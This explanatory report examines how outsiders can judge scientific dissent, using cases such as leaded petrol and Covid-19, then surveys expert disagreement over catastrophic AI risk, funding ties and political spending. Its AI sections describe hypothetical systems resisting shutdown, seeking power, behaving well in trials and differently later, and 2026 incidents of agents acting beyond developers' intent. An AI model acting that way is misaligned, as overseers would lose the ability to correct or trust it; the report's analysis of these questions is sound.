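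Dan Shechtman, another of Miller's examples, had a shorter wait for vindication once he was published. In April 1982 he was studying a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese at a US government laboratory when he saw a pattern with tenfold symmetry. According to textbooks, no crystal could produce such a pattern, because a structure that repeats at regular intervals cannot have that symmetry. The head of his research group asked him to leave the group, and a journal rejected his first paper.

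After Shechtman and three colleagues published in November 1984, other laboratories made the alloy and saw the pattern within months. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, insisted until his death in 1994 that the pattern was misleading and came from ordinary crystals that had grown together. By 1992 the International Union of Crystallography had changed its definition of a crystal. An observer who relied on scientists' general reputations would have sided with Pauling long after most specialists had stopped.

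It is unclear whether this is a counterexample to Vickers. The theorem about repeating structures is still true. The mistake was to assume that every crystal repeats, and nobody knows whether 95% of crystallographers in 1982 would have called that assumption an established fact.

The case of Alice Stewart, a doctor and epidemiologist at Oxford, was much harder to judge at the time. In 1956 and 1958 she reported that children who had died of cancer were about twice as likely as healthy children to have been X-rayed in the womb. She relied on interviews with mothers, and critics reasonably suspected that bereaved mothers would search their memories harder than mothers of healthy children.

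In 1960 Richard Doll, Bradford Hill and William Court Brown published a study of 39,166 children whose mothers had been X-rayed while pregnant. They found nine cases of leukaemia, compared with 10.5 expected. If X-rays had doubled the risk, the chance of a count that low would have been only about 0.3%, so an observer in 1960 had good reason to doubt Stewart. But if X-rays had raised the risk by 40%, the chance of such a low count would have been about 8%. Two years later Brian MacMahon, at Harvard, used hospital records, which do not depend on a mother's memory, and found about 40% more cancer deaths among children X-rayed in the womb.

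Medical bodies turned against routine X-rays in pregnancy during the 1970s, nearly twenty years after Stewart's first report. Doll, who had been right about smoking, co-wrote a review in 1997 that accepted the link. Vindication on one claim doesn't prove a dissenter's other claims. Stewart later argued that low doses of radiation were far more dangerous to nuclear workers than official estimates implied, and many specialists still dispute that.

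Marshall and Warren, Shechtman and Stewart all offered new data that other researchers could check. So did Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, who announced in March 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. By the end of that year, several leading laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the result. New data is therefore a reason to keep watching a dissenter, but independent replication is a much better reason to believe one. Stewart's case shows that a single failed replication may not be enough to dismiss a dissenter.

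### Leaded petrol

In the tobacco and climate disputes, industries promoted doubts about what most scientists believed. But the industry's position on leaded petrol was the accepted view for about forty years, until a geochemist with no medical training overturned it.

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which is caused by fuel igniting too early. The next year, the US Surgeon General asked about the risk to public health. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the reply from Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist. He said that General Motors had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have no detectable lead.

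By 1925 more than a dozen workers had died making the lead additive for petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the leaded petrol industry, won the argument over its product's safety. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, recounts how Kehoe promised that sales would stop at once if anybody showed that leaded petrol was an actual hazard, but said that nobody should abandon such a useful material on the basis of opinion. This put the burden of proof on critics who had almost no data. It also suited the makers whether or not leaded petrol was harmful, since proving a slow harm would take decades, especially if the makers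 controlled the research.

A government committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might cause chronic illness and urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service left that work to the industry.

According to Nriagu, the lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar of his annual salary. Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association.

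Kehoe's central claim was that lead was a normal part of the human body. His evidence was that he had found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and then in villagers outside Mexico City. But as Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, the workers were in a contaminated factory and the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead, so neither group could show how much lead an unexposed person would have.

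Clair Patterson, at the California Institute of Technology, found the problem while using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and from his chemicals kept getting into his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical. According to Caltech, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He also calculated that city air contained about 2,000 times its natural level of lead, or 1 microgram per cubic metre instead of 0.0005.

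The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology.

An observer in 1966 who compared publication records on lead and health would have trusted Kehoe over Patterson. Comparing their funding would have favored Patterson, though less clearly than it seems in hindsight, because he had a substantial contract with the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman reports that Ethyl representatives visited Patterson and tried, in Patterson's words, to "buy me out" with research money. Afterwards Patterson lost the Institute contract and another with the Public Health Service. Some of this account comes from Patterson himself, but if it is accurate, his warnings went against his own interest.

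The best evidence available to an outsider came from Senate hearings in June 1966, and checking it required no knowledge of toxicology. Kehoe testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite the new traffic. A week later, Patterson pointed out that figures from a separate monitoring network, printed on the back of the page Kehoe had quoted from, showed an increase.

Kehoe also told the senators that his own laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, and that makers and distributors of the additives had paid for it. Anyone listening could have worked out that the medical consensus rested largely on one source. By Goldman's reasoning, a thousand doctors who all rely on one laboratory add little to what that laboratory has found. Elliott notes that some scholars of environmental policy use the term "manufactured consensus" for claims that scientists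 agree when there are reasonable opposing views. The term fits leaded petrol well, and Vickers's diversity condition would probably have excluded this consensus too.

None of this proves that Kehoe was lying. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that the industry financed scientists who were willing to support it, and it could have chosen Kehoe because he sincerely held views that suited it. Nriagu and Needleman both admired Patterson, and Needleman was a leading researcher on lead's effects on children, so their portraits of Kehoe may be harsher than a neutral historian's.

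Patterson was vindicated in stages. His evidence of contamination was strong in 1965, but he had much less evidence that typical levels did harm. Kehoe maintained that young children did not develop lead poisoning below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. Later research, summarised by Needleman and Gee, linked lead to damage to children's brains and behaviour at about 5 micrograms per 100 millilitres, roughly a sixteenth of Kehoe's figure.

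Official recognition was slow. A 1972 National Research Council report on airborne lead had contributors with ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* says that, because of these ties, the US Environmental Protection Agency did not base its health assessment on the report.

*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* attributes the removal of lead from gasoline to the damage it did to catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust, so the phase-out was not simply a victory for Patterson's science. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* dates the American phase-out to 1976–1996. It also quotes George Rausch's prediction that people would still have lead in their bodies if it were taken out of the air.

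The phase-out tested that prediction. If most of the lead in people's blood came from natural sources, removing lead from petrol should have made little difference. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that Americans' blood lead fell from 1976, closely matching the decline in the use of leaded petrol. The average for American children dropped from 15 micrograms per 100 millilitres in 1978 to under 4 by the late 1990s. These declines are better evidence for Patterson than the change in the law, but they came half a century after Henderson's warning.

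### "Merchants of doubt" during Covid-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, observers had to judge dissent about a new disease. In October 2020 three epidemiologists, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, published the Great Barrington Declaration. They opposed lockdowns and proposed that people at low risk live normally and build immunity through infection while society protected the vulnerable. Other scientists replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called this approach a dangerous fallacy and claimed to express the scientific consensus.

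In a 2021 preface to her book *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes called the scientists who wrote the Declaration "anti-experts" and pointed out that they had launched it from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank with no medical expertise. That September, Gavin Yamey and David Gorski wrote on the *BMJ*'s opinion site that such scientists were the new merchants of doubt. The *BMJ* later corrected some of the article's factual claims.

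Critics of this comparison argue that it fails at almost every point. Tobacco companies attacked a conclusion that scientists had tested for decades, whereas in 2020 scientists had not had time to reach a consensus on lockdowns. The scientists who wrote the Declaration held senior posts in relevant fields and had expressed similar views before they met at the institute. Gupta had received a grant from a foundation linked to a conservative donor, but she had made her arguments before then. No single industry stood to gain from everything the dissenters said. Epidemiology alone also could not settle the trade-offs that lockdowns involved, such as between infections and lost schooling.

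Oreskes herself says that outsiders may reasonably distrust a scientific community that suppresses dissent, and her critics think this happened with the Great Barrington Declaration. Emails released in December 2021 showed that Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, had called for a "quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration. Asking for a published rebuttal is normal in scientific debate, but it is more worrying when the request comes from the head of the agency that funds much of the country's medical research.

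These arguments make a good case that the three authors were sincere dissenters, but not that everyone who promoted the Declaration was, since a think tank can use honest scientists as the cigarette companies used Berkson. They also don't show that the authors were right. In May 2020 Gupta said that the epidemic in Britain was largely over and on its way out, but more than 80,000 people there died of Covid-19 the following winter. Criticism of long school closures has held up better, as later studies found substantial losses in learning. Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health in 2025, but that was a political appointment and doesn't show that his scientific claims were right.

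There was no consensus on lockdowns, but there was on some other questions about the disease. When Vickers surveyed the audience at a philosophy of science conference in 2023, more than 95% agreed that science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Philosophers are not the relevant experts, but even people who debate scientific truth professionally could distinguish that claim from the disputed ones.

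Elliott reports complaints that journalists were so intent on conveying a consensus about the origin of the COVID-19 virus that they missed weaknesses in the mainstream position and scientists who disagreed. He suspects that the journalists were partly reacting to earlier criticism for giving climate contrarians too much attention. American intelligence agencies were still divided in 2023 over whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory.

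## What AI experts disagree about, and who is dissenting

Experts who argue about catastrophe from AI are often arguing about different claims. The main claim is that people will build AI systems that outperform them at most of the work that brings power, such as research, planning and persuasion, and will then lose control of those systems, resulting in extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. Concerned experts think the probability of all this happening is substantial, while sceptical experts think it is negligible.

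Moderate disagreements about each part can produce a huge disagreement about the whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives the three parts chances of 90%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier parts have come true. These multiply to about 32%. Another expert who gives 50%, 10% and 20% ends up at 1%.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts older scenarios for losing control of AI, in which AI systems rapidly seize power, with newer ones in which they gradually replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. He doubts the gradual scenarios because they leave out the opposition such changes would provoke. An expert could find one kind of scenario absurd and still worry about the other.

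People often confuse two other disputes with this one. The first is about harms AI already causes, such as the spread of misinformation and the exploitation of workers. These could happen whether or not AI later escapes control. The second is about how fast AI is improving. Someone may expect very capable AI within three years and think it will be easy to control, or expect it in fifty and think it will be fatal.

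### What surveys of AI researchers show

The largest surveys come from a series that one research team ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the team, led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers.

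The gap between those two figures shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5% or less, contributing at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least (16.2 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 27%.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace's team asked a separate group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That group's median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. People evidently do not have a precise probability in mind for this risk.

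The team published its 2024 results in September 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) reports that the team surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so the median was 10% or more. Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but Alexander does not say which wording of the question produced the figure, and the median for one wording was already 10% that year. He is also a party to the dispute, as a prominent writer concerned about AI risk.

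Critics often say that worried researchers may be more likely to answer these surveys. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 replied. AI Impacts maintains that critics underestimate how robust the method is. Responses from an audience at Harvard University show how much self-selection can matter. Before a public event on the subject, attendees answered a version of the 2023 question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced since the survey, but much of the difference from the survey's result probably came from who chose to attend.

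Newer studies cover different questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This was a question about policy, and a researcher who puts the risk at 3% could reasonably answer yes.

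Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from zero to certainty (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). A safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) lists about 50%, with no date given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they are about different events under different conditions.

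### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the three computer scientists who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They won it for developing deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts his estimate of the risk at 50%, while Alexander quotes him as saying between 10% and 50%. Hinton argues that a capable system will discover that gaining more control helps with almost any goal, and that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones.

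Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability of catastrophe, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He worries most about agents, AI systems that act on their own to pursue goals, because they may learn to protect themselves. He would rather build systems that explain and predict things without having goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a capable robot given the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. It would have this reason even without a survival instinct or any dislike of humans. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. A robot that isn't sure it is doing the right thing can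 treat somebody reaching for the switch as evidence that it is making a mistake, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. He thinks the danger is serious but that researchers can do something about it.

### Why the sceptics disagree with them, and with each other

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, thinks that people will be able to control advanced AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct part of his argument from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast:

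1. An AI system that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter.
2. Throughout history, people have developed countermeasures to new technologies.
3. Breakthroughs in AI will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will gain a lasting and decisive advantage.
4. So people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually.

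LeCun has also long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals. Russell replies directly with his coffee robot, which resists being switched off without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun answers that engineers can build in guardrails that the machine has to satisfy whatever its task. Both men therefore think a badly specified goal would be dangerous, but LeCun is much more confident that engineers will get the guardrails right.

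Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Even if the technology improves quickly, they argue, organisations adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A system will have to work reliably in less important roles before anyone gives it control over something important, so one that misunderstands its instructions should fail early, before it can do much damage. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on familiar protections such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Concerned experts object that a system could behave well during those early trials and differently later, or that competition could push companies to skip the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first possibility speculative.

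Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects mainly to AI companies' claims about their products. She has argued for years that language models string words together without understanding them. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she calls the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from harm the companies are doing now. This may describe the companies' publicity well, but it does not address the claim about catastrophe, because a company might exaggerate a real danger for its own benefit.

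Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, is harder to classify. In September 2026 he responded to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon". But Marcus also called Coxon's account of dangerous thinking at two leading companies disconcerting and plausible. He is sceptical about the pace of progress but does not think the risk is negligible.

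### Pinker and Alexander

The two sides argued at unusual length in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. On 20 September he challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that such debates reward showmanship, and set out his objections there instead. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker replied again in November.

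Pinker first objects that concerned writers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to observe and experiment to learn about the world.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander says that his argument needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more so, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that different mental abilities tend to be correlated in people, rats and primates, and that successive AI models have improved at translation, poetry and forecasting at the same time.

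This is a good reply to the objection about omniscience, since a system would not need to know everything to outwit people. But it supports only the first part of the disputed claim. To get from "smarter than people" to "out of people's control", Alexander needs an argument about goals, like Russell's.

Pinker had challenged that step in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought it implausible that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it, or that the machine would be brilliant enough to remake matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. In his September letter he still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. The usual answer to the point about stupidity is that a machine might understand what people meant but pursue a different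 goal it acquired in training. The point about testing is stronger, and much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is also about testing.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker reports that Alexander puts the risk of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The 2023 survey gives that complaint some support, since a change of wording doubled the typical answer. But the complaint applies equally to a confident estimate of nearly zero. Robbins also notes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

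### What divides the experts

To study the disagreement systematically, Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break the arguments of Fridman's guests into premises, and sorted them into present facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. Two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find where they conflicted.

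The speakers reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker produced a contradiction in 82% of cases. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI's effects on human relationships. The speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, and rarely about what AI can do today or whether extinction would be bad.

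LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, disagree about how quickly AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects repeated contests between attackers and defenders, while Yampolskiy says there is no second chance after an extinction. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex, self-modifying software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

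Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said, which may differ from what they privately think, so their method cannot detect bad faith. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts. The study can still help an observer see which questions matter, and it suggests that most of these experts would not change their minds just from learning more about current AI systems.

Discussion may do little to narrow the disagreement over AI risk. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants discuss the risk for about two months. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40% and 30% for a broader range of very bad outcomes. So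 much of their disagreement was about how soon such outcomes might happen.

In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as survival and resources. Learning about the arguments may make researchers worry, but researchers who already worry are also more likely to read about them.

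### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things their developers had not intended. Martin says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that these incidents and new warnings from researchers moved the risk from self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

LeCun made his podcast argument before the incidents, but it suggests a way to interpret them. If people always develop countermeasures, an agent that misbehaves and gets caught is an ordinary engineering failure, and fixing it makes the next agent safer. Jerry Kaplan discussed the incidents in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) and was not persuaded by the concerned experts.

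Someone who shares Bengio's fear of agents would see the same behaviour as a sign that developers cannot reliably control even systems that are still weak enough to stop. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

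The incidents are weak evidence if both sides expected them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that concerned experts would have given a 95% chance of such incidents by 2026 and sceptical experts 80%. Seeing them should then raise an observer's odds on the concerned view by a factor of only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. An incident that developers could not reverse for months would be much stronger evidence, because it would be unlikely if LeCun's argument were right.

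### Publication records

Checking who has published research in the field was useful in the climate dispute, but it barely separates the two sides on AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same body of work, and they disagree about AI risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls Bengio the most cited living scientist, but LeCun's record also far exceeds any reasonable test of expertise. Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor all publish research on AI. Pinker and Alexander do not have comparable records in the field, so an observer has to judge their exchange by its arguments.

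Narrowing the search to people who work on the disputed claim itself helped with climate, but it is less helpful with AI. Researchers who specialise in catastrophic risk from AI are mostly concerned, but many chose the subject because they were already worried. Their agreement is partly a result of who entered the field, just as most people who study the dangers of a chemical may have suspected it beforehand. Nobody has yet been able to study a superhuman AI, so even specialists have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Knowing how to build neural networks also doesn't mean knowing how societies adopt technology or how a weapon might kill everyone. Talking Points Memo reports Marcus's complaint that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from.

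### Is there a majority to dissent from?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat that people should address. One of the figures it cites is from the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform humans at every task. That is a minority, although someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may also call it a significant threat. Whether there is a majority depends on the claim:

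| Claim | Support in Grace's surveys | Who would be dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median estimate of 5% or 10% in 2023, depending on the wording | The most worried experts |
| The chance is at least 10% | More than half in 2024 | Somewhat under half of the researchers |
| AI safety research should have higher priority | 72% in 2024 | Researchers who think it already has enough |

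The most worried experts are dissenters too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, is further from the 2023 median than LeCun is. Neither is rejecting settled science, because none of these claims comes near the 95% agreement that Vickers requires for a scientific fact. Even 95% agreement in a survey would not establish a scientific fact here, because the respondents are guessing about the future.

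Even a larger majority would not necessarily deserve deference, because Miller's test requires experts to mean the same thing by their terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that people use "doom" variously to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general.

In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some people inside the industry share this worry. But the statement doesn't show how common the worry is among AI employees, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign, and it gives no probability for the risk.

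### Biddle and Leuschner's conditions applied to AI

Biddle and Leuschner wrote their four conditions for harmful dissent with climate science in mind, which had an established hypothesis for dissenters to reject. Anyone applying the conditions to AI must first choose a hypothesis. If it is that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, the sceptical experts are the dissenters.

**Severe consequences if the dissenters are wrong.** The sceptics easily meet this condition, since wrongly rejecting the hypothesis could contribute to human extinction. But anyone who rejected a prediction of the end of the world would also meet it, however poor the evidence for that prediction. The condition measures only the stakes, so it cannot show whether the warning deserves belief.

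**Violation of established standards.** AI researchers have no convention for estimating the risk of losing control like the toxicologists' rule about test animals. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about what will happen if AI systems begin to design better ones. Neither a sceptic nor a concerned expert who puts the risk at 50% can therefore be accused of breaking such a convention. General standards still apply to both, such as quoting opponents accurately and reporting a survey question as the researchers asked it.

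Sceptical experts seem to meet the condition of protecting producers at the public's expense. Wrongly dismissing the risk would harm the public, while a false alarm would lose AI companies sales through needless restrictions. But several producers are issuing the warnings themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. If Bender is right that such talk makes the products seem powerful, a false alarm could help the companies. Experts on both sides also have financial ties to the industry.

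**Different people bear the two risks.** A cigarette executive could profit from smoking without being a smoker, but human extinction would also kill the people who run AI companies. The sceptics therefore do not meet this condition under the most extreme version of the hypothesis. They come closer to meeting it if the catastrophe is smaller, such as an attack on one country's power grid, because the company's shareholders might live elsewhere. The harms and benefits could also come at different times. An executive who expects to earn a fortune in the next five years might accept a danger that mostly threatens people who are now children.

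## Money and organised campaigns in the AI dispute

Most prominent people in the dispute over catastrophic AI risk have a job, an investment or a cause that depends on its outcome. An observer who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have few experts left. It is more useful to ask which position each expert's interest favours, and whether the expert would say the same things without the money.

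### Salaries, shares and grants

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Both companies pay researchers partly in shares. Strict regulation could make those shares less valuable, which gives employees a reason to play down the risk. But some critics think alarming talk raises the companies' value by making their products look powerful. Unless observers know which effect is larger, they can't tell from an employee's shares whether that employee is more likely to play down the risk or exaggerate it.

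LeCun dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years while he worked at Meta, which stood to gain from light regulation. He kept that view after leaving around the end of 2025 to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, so his Meta salary does not explain it well. He still has a stake, because his company is a bet that language models, which OpenAI and Anthropic sell, will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he gains if investors think his rivals are exaggerating.

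Much of the money on the concerned side comes from philanthropists. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, that Moskovitz and a few others have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The other donors include Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. The total covers research as well as advocacy, so it does not measure spending on publicity.

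Some of this money supports leading experts who worry about AI. Russell's research centre at Berkeley opened in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. He had already warned about superintelligent machines in a 2014 newspaper article, so the grant cannot have created his opinion, but it helped him train younger researchers, many of whom share his concerns. Selective funding has the same effect on a head-count of experts whether the funder is a drug company or a charity, so the number of specialists who worry about AI partly reflects how much donors have spent on the field.

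Barnes and Bero showed that reviewers' ties to the tobacco industry predicted their conclusions about passive smoking. A similar study for AI would compare risk estimates from company employees, people on safety grants and researchers with neither. In 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, company researchers took the prospect of explosive AI progress more seriously than academics did, which is some evidence against the idea that company pay simply makes people reassuring. But the sample is tiny, and the companies may attract people who already expect rapid progress.

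### The political committees

Two rival networks spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026. Both use super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. Both also have links to "dark money" groups, which can spend on politics without naming theirs.

Leading the Future, which opposes regulation that it thinks would hold back AI, started in August 2025. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports from official filings that the group received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and support safety rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action.

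Anthropic said the money it gave Public First Action could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Yet the group passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers its whole $40 million gift, the super PAC money came from other donors, whom the group does not have to name. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing those donors' money for elections.

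| Group | Position | What is known about its money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against regulation that would constrain AI | $125 million, from named donors |
| Public First Action | For safety rules | $40 million from Anthropic; other donors undisclosed |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Leading the Future's candidates | $1.65 million in new donations, announced in October 2026 |
| Tomorrow Together | For safety rules | $4 million in spending, announced in October 2026 |
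| Build American AI | For the AI industry | Donors undisclosed; connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz |
| Innovation Council Action | For the AI industry | Donors undisclosed; linked to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump |

Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million given to groups affiliated with the AI industry before the election. That figure includes Anthropic's donations, so it does not measure the amount spent against AI regulation.

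Very little of this spending paid for arguments about AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million to a committee aimed at Democrats and another $20 million to one aimed at Republicans. One praised a candidate in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, while the other promoted a candidate in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also changed their tone about Trump to suit the audience. None of the advertisements Koltai cites as examples mentions AI. They may help elect legislators who share the donors' views, but they give voters no reason to doubt or believe any claim about AI risk.

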